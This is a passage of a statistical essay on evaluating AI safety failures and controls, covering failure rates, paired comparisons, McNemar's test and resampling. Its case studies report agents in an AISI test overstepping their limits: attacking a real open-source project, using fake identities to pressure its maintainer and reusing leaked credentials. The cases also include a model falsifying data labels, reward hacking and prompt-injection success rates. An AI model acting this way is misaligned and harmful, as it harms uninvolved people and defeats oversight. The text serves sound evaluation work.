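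Broadwater objects to relying on adversarial tests that probe a few prompts to find the worst case. Such tests adapt to the model and concentrate on particular prompts, so they don't measure how often failures occur in a risk category or across the whole system. He adds that their results are hard to compare across models for the same reason.

A test that checks only whether a severe failure can happen will tend to find one if it is long enough. A bank with a million agent runs a month also can't learn much from knowing that a failure occurred at least once in 100 test runs. It needs a failure rate to estimate how many failures to expect in a million runs.

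Still, a single severe failure is a good reason to investigate, whatever the rate. The run-level rate is more useful afterwards, when a developer must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For assessing attacks, the chance that at least one of a stated number of attempts succeeds is a hard measure to replace, provided that the number is realistic for the attackers.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

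In July 2026, agents being tested at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI had asked them to break into simulated computer networks and find protected data. It had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer stopped it, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

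AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The runs covered seven models and two simulated networks. Subtracting the published figures for the two models involved gives the remaining entries in this table:

| Model | Runs | Failed runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 2 |
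| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 19 |

Willison (2026) quotes a sentence from AISI's technical report that gives the 122 attempts and the 19 instances but leaves out the 10 failed runs. A reader could easily divide 19 by 122 and conclude that about 16% of the runs failed, nearly twice the true share of 8.2%. Even the true share doesn't match any single model's failure rate, because it averages one model that failed in a fifth of its runs with several that never failed.

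Incidence is of little use here because, with two challenges, it could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The challenges were also not quite fixed test items, because in a number of runs an error in the task description led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the intended scope.

The event count also depends on where one action ends and the next begins. OpenAI (2026) describes the two actions by its own model, one of which combined using a credential that another company's agent had left in public, trying to get around account limits, and opening accounts with outside services. Another investigator could reasonably have counted these as three actions. AISI says that the 19 cases were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. Some agents also found and reused what earlier ones had left online, so the ten failed runs are not independent.

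The list of actions was useful for responding to the incident in a way that a failure rate would not have been. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had contacted.

AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts or outside tests. The open internet access and disabled filters are reason enough not to apply the 20.9% to ordinary users of Mythos 5.

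### From an incident to a rate

In October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack, and Anthropic published its own analysis. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the test from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these runs. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of runs under similar conditions.

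The 83% is consistent with the 20.9% in the July test because every replay started partway through the task. An agent that started from the beginning might solve the task, give up or try something else before reaching a similar point. In effect, the replays estimate the failure probability of one prompt, which Anthropic chose because of what had happened. They are therefore a good way to compare models in this situation, but they don't measure how often an agent gets into it.

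Replays also help find causes, because researchers can change one detail and see whether the rate changes. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that AISI gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions, the summary made clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, and the model sometimes agreed that the attack would cause harm and then went ahead.

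This makes it unlikely that the model attacked only because it lacked information about its target. It doesn't reveal the cause, and AISI says finding it would take further experiments and more information about the model's training. The analysis also covers only cybersecurity tests, and models may behave differently when they suspect they are in a simulation.

### Prompt injection per query and within 15 attempts

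OpenAI's document on Astra reports resistance to indirect prompt injection in two ways. In OpenAI's automated tests, the defence's average success rate per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Both results compare models, so neither measures the effect of adding a single control.

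The per-query failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18, while Gray Swan's figure fell by a factor of about three. The 15 attempts can explain only part of this difference. If every attempt had a 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts 44% of the time. At 0.21% per attempt, the figure would be 3.1%, which is still an improvement by a factor of 14.

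Differences in the attacks must therefore account for much of the gap. OpenAI used an automated attacker, and Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. We can roughly estimate the difference from Gray Swan's result. If attempts are independent and every scenario is equally vulnerable, an 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts implies a 0.59% chance per attempt. If some scenarios are more vulnerable than others, the average chance per attempt must be higher. Gray Swan's attacks were thus probably at least two or three times as effective against Astra as OpenAI's.

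Gray Swan has since started a public tracker of AI hazards, which also mixes the two kinds of measure. According to the news site iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result for prompt injection in December 2026, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst, at 94.3%. The second figure is 41 times the first, but the same backwards calculation gives per-attempt rates of about 0.16% and 17%, which differ by a factor of more than 100. The rate of at least one failure can't exceed 100%, so it understates how much worse the weakest systems are.

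The tracker's figures for reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task, appear to be averages over many runs. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios. This can't be the share of scenarios with at least one failure, because one scenario out of 25 would already be 4%. The model could have cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario, or occasionally in all 25. Comparing the 0.8% with Gemini's 2.3% therefore doesn't show that prompt injection is the bigger problem.

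### One verdict for 627 requests

In October 2026 the London-based organization Tech Against Terrorism published a test of 134 models on 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack would need answered. The National reports that 81 models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and two provisionally passed. By this count, 98.5% of the models failed.

The same test also produced much lower figures. Users who said they were terrorists intending to commit an atrocity received a usable response in just under 2% of cases, and users who said they were safety researchers received one in 16.9%.

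These results are compatible if one bad answer is enough for a model to fail. The National doesn't state the rule for the verdicts, but its categories suggest that a model's worst answer decided them. Under such a rule, the number of requests affects the verdict as the number of runs affects incidence. If answers were independent, a model that gave a usable response to 1% of requests would have about a 0.2% chance of getting through all 627 without failing. Even at one usable response per 1,000 requests, a model would fail nearly half the time.

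The verdict suits a government that wants to know how many available models would give a would-be attacker any useful help. It is much less useful to a company choosing between models, because 132 of them failed, and some may have given a single piece of useful advice while others answered almost everything. The company would need each model's rate of usable responses. Only the rates show the difference between users who said they were terrorists and those who said they were researchers. That difference points developers to a specific weakness, since the models appear to have judged requests by their stated purpose.

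## Measuring the change a control makes on the same prompts

To measure a control's effect, testers run the same prompts with and without it and compare the results for each prompt. Overall failure rates can show that the system improved on average, but the prompt-by-prompt comparison also shows which prompts stopped failing, which still fail, and which started failing.

### Running a matched comparison

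In a matched comparison, both rounds use the same prompts, runs per prompt, settings and judge, so the control is the only difference. A careful test goes like this:

1. Before making any runs, write down the safety criterion, the number of runs per prompt and the main measure.
2. Fix the list of prompts, and record how you chose them.
3. Run every prompt the stated number of times in each condition, and restore the starting environment before every run. Alternate between the conditions, so that if the provider changes something during the test, the change affects both.
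4. Have the judge label the runs without knowing which condition they came from, as far as the transcripts allow.
5. Put the two results for each prompt side by side.

A test with many possible comparisons will usually produce a few impressive results by luck. To guard against this, *Safe by Accident* (2026), which tested whether programs written by language models still work correctly after a crash, fixed its main comparisons before the main study and labelled the rest exploratory. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) made 40 comparisons of models' verdicts on the same items under different instructions, and set a stricter standard for significance to allow for that number.

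### The four-way table

Suppose testers run each of 200 prompts ten times without a control and ten times with it. Each prompt then falls into one of four groups.

| | Failed at least once with the control | No failures with the control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed at least once without the control | 12 (persisting) | 48 (cleared) | 60 |
| No failures without the control | 3 (newly failing) | 137 (clean) | 140 |
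| Total | 15 | 185 | 200 |

Prompt-level incidence at 10 runs falls from 30% (60/200) without the control to 7.5% (15/200) with it. This is a reduction of 22.5 percentage points, or 75% of the original figure.

The net improvement is 45 prompts, but 51 prompts changed groups, including three that newly failed. The control may have caused these three failures. For example, an office agent that must ask for approval might send a confidential contract to an outside address when asking whether it may share it. The three prompts may also have been able to fail all along and happened to pass all ten runs in the first round. Reading the failed runs is the quickest way to find out which explanation is right.

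### A 95% interval for the drop

The drop of 22.5 points is an estimate, and another set of similar prompts would give a somewhat different one. To see how different, give each prompt a score $d_i$: 1 if it cleared, −1 if it newly failed, and 0 if it stayed the same. With $b=48$ cleared prompts, $c=3$ newly failing prompts and $M=200$ prompts in all, the average score is the drop in incidence:

$$D=\frac{b-c}{M}=\frac{45}{200}=0.225$$

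The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Each of the 51 changed prompts has a squared score of 1, and all the others have 0, so the variance is

$$\frac{b+c}{M}-D^2=0.255-0.0506=0.2044$$

Dividing by the number of prompts and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.2044}{200}}=0.032$$

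The drop is 22.5 points. Its 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.3 points, either way, so it runs from about 16 to 29 points.

If the testers treated the two rounds as unrelated samples, they would combine the separate standard errors of the 30% and the 7.5%, and the margin would be 7.3 points. They would need about 270 prompts to bring it back to 6.3. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that pairing the results reduces the margin because some prompts are harder in both conditions, and subtracting one result from the other for each prompt removes much of that shared variation. In one of his examples, where the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance by a third.

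This calculation is an approximation that works badly when only a few prompts change groups. Researchers with small samples often use Newcombe's interval for paired proportions, which works better, but too little data can still make the interval wide. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) used it to compare two models' answers to the same questions, and in one condition the interval extended about 25 points each way.

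### McNemar's test

McNemar's test asks whether chance alone could explain the difference between the two rounds. It uses only the prompts that changed groups.

Suppose the control does nothing, so a given prompt has the same probability $q$ of failing at least once in each round. Its chance of failing only in the first round is $q(1-q)$, and its chance of failing only in the second is $(1-q)q$. These chances are equal for every prompt, even if $q$ varies widely between prompts. A useless control should therefore produce about as many newly failing prompts as cleared ones.

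In the example, 51 prompts changed groups, 48 in one direction and 3 in the other. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about twice in 100 billion sets of 51 tosses. This probability is the test's *p-value*, and by convention researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%.

With fewer changed prompts, the version of the test matters. If five prompts stop failing and none start failing, the exact test gives a p-value of 6.25%, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 3.1%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and concluded that the exact one is too cautious and the mid-p one is better. However, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a programming library for comparing model evaluations, uses the exact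 version when fewer than 25 items changed and an approximation otherwise.

McNemar's test can miss real effects because it uses only whether a prompt failed at all. In the office-agent test, one prompt stopped failing, one started failing and two continued to fail. McNemar's test shows no change, although the number of failed runs fell from six to three. It would also show no change if a control stopped 20 prompts from failing and caused 20 others to fail.

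### Resampling by prompt

Testers can get an interval for almost any measure by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples from their own data. In the example, a program picks 200 prompts at random from the 200 in the test, putting each one back after picking it, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. Each time it picks a prompt, it includes all of that prompt's runs, ten without the control and ten with it. The program calculates the drop for this new set, repeats the procedure perhaps 10,000 times, and uses the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same method works for the run-level failure rate, the number of prohibited acts per run or a percentage reduction.

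The program has to pick whole prompts because runs of the same prompt resemble one another. In the earlier comparison of controls A and B, 100 of the 1,000 runs without a control failed, all on 20 of the 100 prompts. The margin on this 10% failure rate is 1.9 points if the runs are treated as independent, but 3.9 points if the prompts are treated as the independent units. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers for this reason.

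Prompts can also resemble one another, as when testers write ten versions of the same request. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resampled whole questions along with all their rewordings. In a reading test with several questions on each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. *Safe by Accident* used 24 programming tasks in its crash tests and resampled whole tasks within each task category. Its interval for the overall share of unsafe programs ran from 29% to 49%. Asking for more programs per task could have narrowed the interval only to a limited extent, because there would still have been 24 tasks.

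These intervals treat the prompts as a sample from a larger population, so they suit claims about similar requests. If a developer cares only about these 200 prompts, the differences between prompts no longer add uncertainty, and the interval should be narrower. Testers usually write or select safety prompts by hand, so the larger population may be poorly defined, and no interval accounts for kinds of request that nobody thought to include.

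### What "cleared" means

A cleared prompt has passed only ten runs with the control, so it may still fail in later runs. A prompt with a 5% failure probability passes ten runs in a row about 60% of the time. If all 48 cleared prompts still had a 5% failure probability, about 19 would fail at least once in another ten runs.

In Keita Broadwater's repeated-sampling experiments, reported in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, the results for most prompts stabilized only after about 20 to 50 runs. Ten runs per prompt are enough to show that a control had an effect across 200 prompts, but usually too few to conclude that any one prompt has been fixed.

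The label "persisting" also doesn't show how much a prompt's failure rate changed. A prompt that failed in nine of ten runs without the control and one of ten with it is in the same group as a prompt that failed in nine of ten both times. Testers can show the difference by publishing each prompt's number of failed runs next to its group, such as "9 of 10, then 1 of 10".

### Percentage reductions depend on the number of runs

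Developers often state a control's effect as a percentage reduction, such as the 75% in the example. For incidence, this percentage depends on the number of runs per prompt. Suppose a control lowers every prompt's failure probability from 20% to 2%.

| Runs per prompt | Incidence without the control | Incidence with the control | Drop in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 2.0% | 18.0 | 90% |
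| 10 | 89.3% | 18.3% | 71.0 | 80% |
| 50 | 100.0% | 63.6% | 36.4 | 36% |
| 150 | 100.0% | 95.2% | 4.8 | 5% |

The control is equally good in every row, but the relative reduction shrinks towards zero with more runs of each prompt, because nearly every prompt then fails at least once even with the control. The drop in percentage points rises at first and then falls, so it also depends on the number of runs. A developer who wanted to report a large percentage reduction could get one by running each prompt only once.

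Failure probability varies between real prompts, which usually weakens the effect. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It succeeded every time on 77 of them and never on 28, and 32% of all runs failed. If every task had had a 32% chance of failure on each run, about 95% of the tasks would have failed at least once in eight runs, but only 49% did. These were failures of skill, and safety failures may be less concentrated, but Qwen's failures on AIR-Bench also fell on a minority of prompts.

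If a control completely repairs some prompts and leaves the others alone, the reduction in incidence can be the same at any number of runs. Control B in the earlier example worked this way and cut incidence by 80% at both one run and ten. Control A made all 20 failing prompts fail less often, and its reduction dropped from 80% at one run to zero at ten. Broadwater and Broadwater's safety instruction was between the two, reducing the number of failing StrongREJECT prompts by 76% at 5 runs and 68% at 25.

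A report that gives a percentage reduction in incidence should therefore also give the number of runs, and preferably the incidence before and after the control. The reduction in the run-level failure rate doesn't have this problem.

### Retesting only the prompts that failed

Testers with a limited budget may add a control and then rerun only the prompts that failed without it, which makes the control look more effective than it is. Suppose that 1,000 prompts each fail 5% of the time, and testers run each of them once. About 50 will fail. If the testers rerun those 50 once each without changing anything, about 2.5 will fail again on average, so failures will appear to have fallen by 95%.

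The 50 prompts were no worse than the other 950. They had bad luck in the first round that didn't carry over to the second. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Francis Galton described it in the nineteenth century, when he noticed that the children of very tall parents were, on average, shorter than their parents.

The size of the illusion depends on how failures are spread. If each prompt has failure probability $p_i$ and testers rerun only those that failed in a single run, the expected failure rate on the rerun is

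$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

When every $p_i$ is 5%, only 5% of the prompts that failed in the first round are expected to fail again, even if the control does nothing. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, about 50 fail in the first round and about 25 of those fail again. If 50 prompts always fail, all 50 fail again and the retest shows no false improvement. A retest therefore overstates the control's effect more when failures are more erratic.

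Some real verdicts vary enough between runs for this to matter. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* reports a test in which Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice, with nothing changed between the two rounds. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but the two verdicts matched on only 11 items. Of the other seven, four went from rejected to accepted and three went the other way. Someone who had retested only the nine rejected items would have seen rejections fall to five and might have credited the drop to whatever they had done in between.

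Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem. People tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, as *The need to control for regression to the mean* (2015) points out, so many would feel better soon afterwards even with a useless treatment. Trials therefore give some patients a placebo. Both groups drift back towards their usual state, so the difference between them shows what the treatment did.

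### Test sets built from earlier failures

Developers often build test sets from prompts that earlier models handled badly, because they learn little from prompts that every model passes. OpenAI does this for its main safety benchmarks. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, it used attacker models to write prompts that would break earlier GPT models. On the high-risk biology prompts in this set, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and Astra refused 97.3% of the time.

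Luck explains little of this gap, since Sol still failed on about 94% of the prompts when OpenAI scored it on the finished set. However, the attackers looked for prompts that made older models fail, and nobody added a matching set of prompts that made Astra fail but not Sol. In terms of the four-way table, the set has many prompts that could clear and few that could newly fail. Astra may well be far more robust than Sol, but the size of the gap partly reflects how OpenAI built the test. OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected for this reason.

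Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. This reduces the concern that Astra had simply learned to recognize one attacker's style. But the comparison is still biased against older models if that attacker was also trying to beat them.

The simplest remedy for bad luck in the first round is to use those runs only to find failing prompts, then run the chosen prompts again both with and without the control. In the example of the 50 unlucky prompts, the new runs would produce about 2.5 failures without the control and about the same number with a control that does nothing. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* (2025) recommends repeated measurements before treatment in pain trials for similar reasons. It also suggests giving each patient both the treatment and the placebo at different times, although this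 fails if the first treatment has lasting effects. AI testers rarely have that problem, because they can restore an agent to its starting state or keep a copy of the old model.

Researchers can also study selected failures safely by comparing several treatments of them. In the repair experiment in *Safe by Accident*, ten models tried to fix each of 265 programs that had already failed a crash test. The models received one of three kinds of feedback: a general statement that the program didn't meet the requirement, the findings of a simple code check, or the crash that had broken it. The general feedback is a baseline, so differences between the three can't come from the selection.

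Another remedy is to hold out some prompts from the developers and test the control on those. Developers who read the failing prompts while writing an instruction or tuning a filter may produce a control that works on those prompts and few others. Testing on held-out prompts reveals this, but rerunning the "before" condition doesn't, because the control does work on the prompts the developers read.

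After people playing the role of attackers found weaknesses in OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, OpenAI updated the confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios. It reports that the updates mitigated the problems in those scenarios, and it rightly limits the claim to them. But it also says that attacks on the agents were often difficult to reproduce. An attack that works one time in ten will fail on a single retest 90% of the time even without an update, so the retests are convincing only if OpenAI repeated the attacks under both the old and new policies.

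### OpenAI's test of the confirmation policy

OpenAI published a before-and-after comparison of a single control by testing with and without the confirmation policy. The tasks took place in realistic versions of email, web browsers, project management software and similar programs. They had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI reports the rate of misaligned outcomes overall and in seven categories.

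| Misaligned outcomes | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration (sending data where it shouldn't go) | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
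| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by 57% and Astra's by 12%. It cut the rates of two smaller models in the same test, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, by 63% and 58%. The largest change for Sol was in unauthorized transactions, which makes sense because the policy tells the agent to ask before making purchases.

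OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, the runs per task or any confidence intervals for this test. Sol's improvement of 10.8 points is still very probably real, unless the runs came from only a handful of tasks. About 75 independent runs in each condition would be enough to distinguish it from chance, and the test must have been larger than that, because a rate of 0.2% is impossible with fewer than about 400 runs.

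Astra's drop of 0.4 points is much less certain. The number of tasks needed to distinguish it from zero depends on how many of the same tasks failed with and without the policy, which can't be determined from the overall rates. If the policy fixed some failing tasks and caused no new failures, about 1,000 tasks with one run each would be enough. If entirely different tasks failed with the policy than without it, OpenAI would need about 15,000.

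The two increases for Astra are weak evidence that the policy does harm. Service disruption rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, which could be one or two failed runs out of a few hundred, and data exfiltration rose by only 0.2 points. Across the four models and seven categories, the failure rate fell in 20 of the 28 before-and-after pairs, stayed the same in five and rose in three. We would expect a few small increases by chance. Still, exfiltration makes up a good part of Astra's remaining failures, and the policy seems to have done little to reduce it. OpenAI could quickly check whether the same tasks failed both times.

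The change of model also mattered more than the policy. Sol with the policy had a rate of 8.0%, more than twice Astra's rate without it.

### When only the averages are public

In the 200-prompt example, a reader who knew only that incidence fell from 30% to 7.5% couldn't fill in the four-way table. Between 0 and 15 prompts could be newly failing, with between 45 and 60 cleared, so the margin of error on the drop could be anywhere from 5.8 to 7.9 points. That range hardly matters for a drop of 22.5 points, but for a small change it can determine whether the change is distinguishable from zero.

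OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work shows that averages are sometimes enough to detect a difference. It resampled the same 54,218 tasks with two models, Sol and Astra. Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above and Astra received 34. Assuming no task received more than one such flag per model, the evidence for a difference is weakest if the models failed on completely different tasks. McNemar's test would then have 107 changed tasks, split 73 to 34, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 1,000 times. Any overlap in the failed tasks would strengthen the result. The same arithmetic would apply to a control.

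Missing results for individual questions can also leave a comparison unresolved. Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' published scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. The results for each question weren't public, so he had to treat the models' scores as unrelated samples. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were then too small to distinguish from chance. He expects a paired test, which compares models question by question, would be more sensitive and might settle some of them.

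### Should developers publish both conditions?

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that developers should routinely report results from before and after safety measures, because either result alone can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request may seem safe, but if it has dangerous knowledge, anyone who gets past the refusals or steals the model can use that knowledge. A model may also seem safe because it lacks dangerous knowledge, but if it never refuses, the developer's safety measures may not be ready for a more capable successor.

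The researchers illustrate this with four models from 2024. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75%. On 39 openly dangerous requests based on those questions, GPT-4o complied about half the time and o1 at most 15% of the time. The knowledge test alone would not have shown this difference. The researchers set the thresholds for concern at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, which *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the proposal, calls arbitrary.

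Bowen and colleagues define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing, and they mainly want to know how much harm it could help someone do. Their "after" test measures how often the protected model refuses. Because the two tests measure different things, readers couldn't use the results to calculate what any particular control achieved. For that, the developer would have to give both versions the same prompts and score the answers in the same way. The proposal also deals mainly with misuse by people, and Bowen and colleagues accept that it does little for models that might deceive their developers.

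One objection is that a single good result is enough to show that a model is safe to release. If the model can't help with a weapon, its refusal rate on weapons questions doesn't affect that conclusion. Bowen and colleagues reply that the results should also guide planning for later models. This is reasonable, but it supports running both tests more than it supports publishing them.

The stronger objections concern danger and cost. Attackers could learn from detailed results on an unprotected model which models are worth attacking and what to ask for. OpenAI says that its fuller internal report on the safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and Luna contains some information that would be useful to attackers. An unprotected version may also not exist, since developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together. They would then have to build one and guard it against theft. Bowen and colleagues think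 that strict access rules can manage this risk. As a fallback, they suggest that a company could say only whether a model crossed a stated threshold, or give the full results confidentially to a government institute that would publish a summary.

Confidential disclosure seems right for tests of biological or chemical weapons knowledge. A threshold would also protect the details, but it can't show how much difference a control made. The cost objection is weaker for companies that already build unprotected models for their own tests, as OpenAI did for some of its biology tests of Astra.

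Both objections are weak for controls like the confirmation policy. Switching off an instruction takes little work, and OpenAI has already published the failure rates without it. The four-way table would add almost no risk, because it contains only four counts. A full table of results by prompt could identify prompts by code numbers instead of their text, and outside researchers could still calculate the intervals.

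## Why two sets of runs may not be comparable

A matched comparison changes only the control. Readers often have to compare figures from tests that also differ in other ways, such as a developer's results from different years or results from two evaluators. The gap between such figures may come from the number of runs, the choice of prompts, the judge or the test conditions instead of the control.

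### Unequal numbers of runs

Suppose a control halves every prompt's failure probability per run, from 2% to 1%, but the testers make 5 runs per prompt without the control and 20 with it. The expected incidence, meaning the share of prompts that fail at least once, rises from 9.6% to 18.2% even though each run is half as likely to fail. With 5 runs per prompt in both rounds, it would fall from 9.6% to 4.9%.

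Testers who know how often each prompt failed can use the estimator described earlier to estimate the longer round's incidence at 5 runs. Readers who have only the published incidence can still work out a range for it. On average, each extra run finds no more new failing prompts than the run before it, so incidence at 5 runs is at least a quarter of incidence at 20 runs. It also can't be higher than incidence at 20. For the round with the control, this gives a range of 4.6% to 18.2%. The 9.6% from the other round falls inside that range, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether the control helped. If incidence in the longer round had been 8%, it would have been below 9.6% even with the extra runs, and chance variation would have been the only reason to doubt the improvement.

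OpenAI's system card for Astra contains a more extreme case. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception, gave two models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. The rates of 0.17% and 36% are still comparable, but whether a model ever falsified labels depends on the number of runs. Both models did so at least once, but if Astra had been given only 100 runs, as Sol was, it would have had an 84% chance at its measured rate of never doing so.

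### Adaptive stopping

Some tools deliberately make the number of runs unequal to save money. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces one called optstop, which tracks a credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) for each prompt and each group of prompts as results come in. Optstop stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the group gets all its planned runs.

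Removing runs with optstop works well for estimating an average. In a test with 200 prompts and 10 planned runs of each, *Knowing When to Stop* reports that optstop removed between 57% and 97% of the runs and led to the same overall conclusions. But it works poorly for measuring incidence. Removing 97% of the 2,000 runs leaves about 60, so at least 140 of the 200 prompts would have no runs to show whether they fail.

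Simpler stopping rules can also distort the results. According to AISI's *Early Stopping*, the institute's testing software, Inspect, lets testers skip a prompt's remaining runs once the results have been consistent. If testers drop a prompt that passes its first three runs, a prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of recording no failures. Over a full ten runs, that chance would be 60%.

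Stopping at the first failure causes a different problem. Suppose testers run each prompt until it fails, up to ten runs. If every prompt fails 10% of the time, the average of the prompts' observed failure rates will be about 24%, because a prompt that fails on its first run is recorded as failing 100% of the time. Dividing all failures by all runs gives the correct 10% here, but it gives the wrong rate when some prompts fail more often than others. If half of the prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, the true rate is 25%, but dividing failures by runs gives about 8%, because each prompt that never fails gets ten runs and each of the others gets about two.

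The estimator for a common number of runs can't correct for such rules. As with follow-up tests of selected prompts, the remedy is to calculate incidence only from the runs that every prompt received. The tool can then allocate the remaining runs.

Testers should also check which outcome the tool treats as rare. Optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, because a capability test may be run to find a single rare success. In a safety test, the rare outcome is usually failure, so a tester who records safe runs as successes may never trigger this precaution. Recording failures as the "successes" would be safer.

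### Repeated runs are not new prompts

Two tests with 100 runs each can contain very different amounts of information. One hundred prompts with one run each cover 100 situations, while five prompts with 20 runs each cover only five. The *design effect* measures how much this clustering matters. With $k$ runs per prompt, it is

$$1+(k-1)\rho$$

The symbol $\rho$ (rho) stands for the share of the variation between runs that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if all prompts have the same failure probability, and 1 if every prompt either always fails or never fails.

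The formula follows from splitting the variance in two. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single run's result. Differences between prompts account for $\rho\sigma^2$, and chance within a prompt accounts for $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Running each prompt $k$ times averages out only the second part. For a test with $M$ prompts, the variance of the overall failure rate is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{Mk}\left[1+(k-1)\rho\right]$$

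The first factor on the right, $\sigma^2/Mk$, is the variance of the mean of $Mk$ independent runs. The design effect multiplies this variance, so dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

For five prompts with 20 runs each and $\rho=0.9$, the design effect is 18.1, so the 100 runs carry about as much information as 5 or 6 independent runs. Making 1,000 runs of each prompt would hardly help, because the 5,000 runs would still be equivalent to fewer than six independent runs. In the earlier example of controls A and B, the round without a control had a $\rho$ of about 0.38 and a design effect of 4.4, so its 1,000 runs were equivalent to about 225 independent runs.

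Robocurve's RoboHarm test runs 20 trials of each of five prompts, so each prompt makes up a fifth of the score. If one model always failed on two prompts and another always failed on one, their failure rates would be 40% and 20%. Someone who treated the 100 trials per model as independent would calculate that chance produces such a gap less than once in 500 times. But the whole gap comes from a single prompt, and replacing that prompt with a similar one might remove it. Readers should therefore look at each model's results on the five prompts before its total.

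As with the intervals described earlier, clustering matters less if the claim is only about the prompts in the test. A developer can tell from twenty runs of one prompt that a model nearly always fails on it.

### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model* can handle both clustering and unequal numbers of runs. It treats the prompts' failure probabilities as draws from one distribution, and it estimates that distribution and the individual probabilities at the same time. Estimates for prompts with few runs then depend partly on the results for the other prompts.

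Researchers often use a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. If the whole set of results suggests an average failure probability of 5% and a $\rho$ of 0.2, the estimate for a prompt that failed in $c$ of $n$ runs is

$$\frac{0.2+c}{4+n}$$

This has the same effect as adding four runs, with a total of 0.2 failures, to each prompt's results. A prompt that failed in one of five runs gets an estimated failure rate of 13% instead of 20%. A prompt that failed in ten of 50 runs also has an observed rate of 20%, but its estimate is 19% because four extra runs have less effect on a larger sample.

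The fitted distribution also gives the expected incidence at any number of runs, so testers can compare two rounds at the same number of runs even if both were uneven. In this example, the expected incidence is about 17% at 5 runs and 32% at 20. To compare a system with and without a control, testers can include the control in the statistical model and estimate both its average effect and how much that effect varies between prompts.

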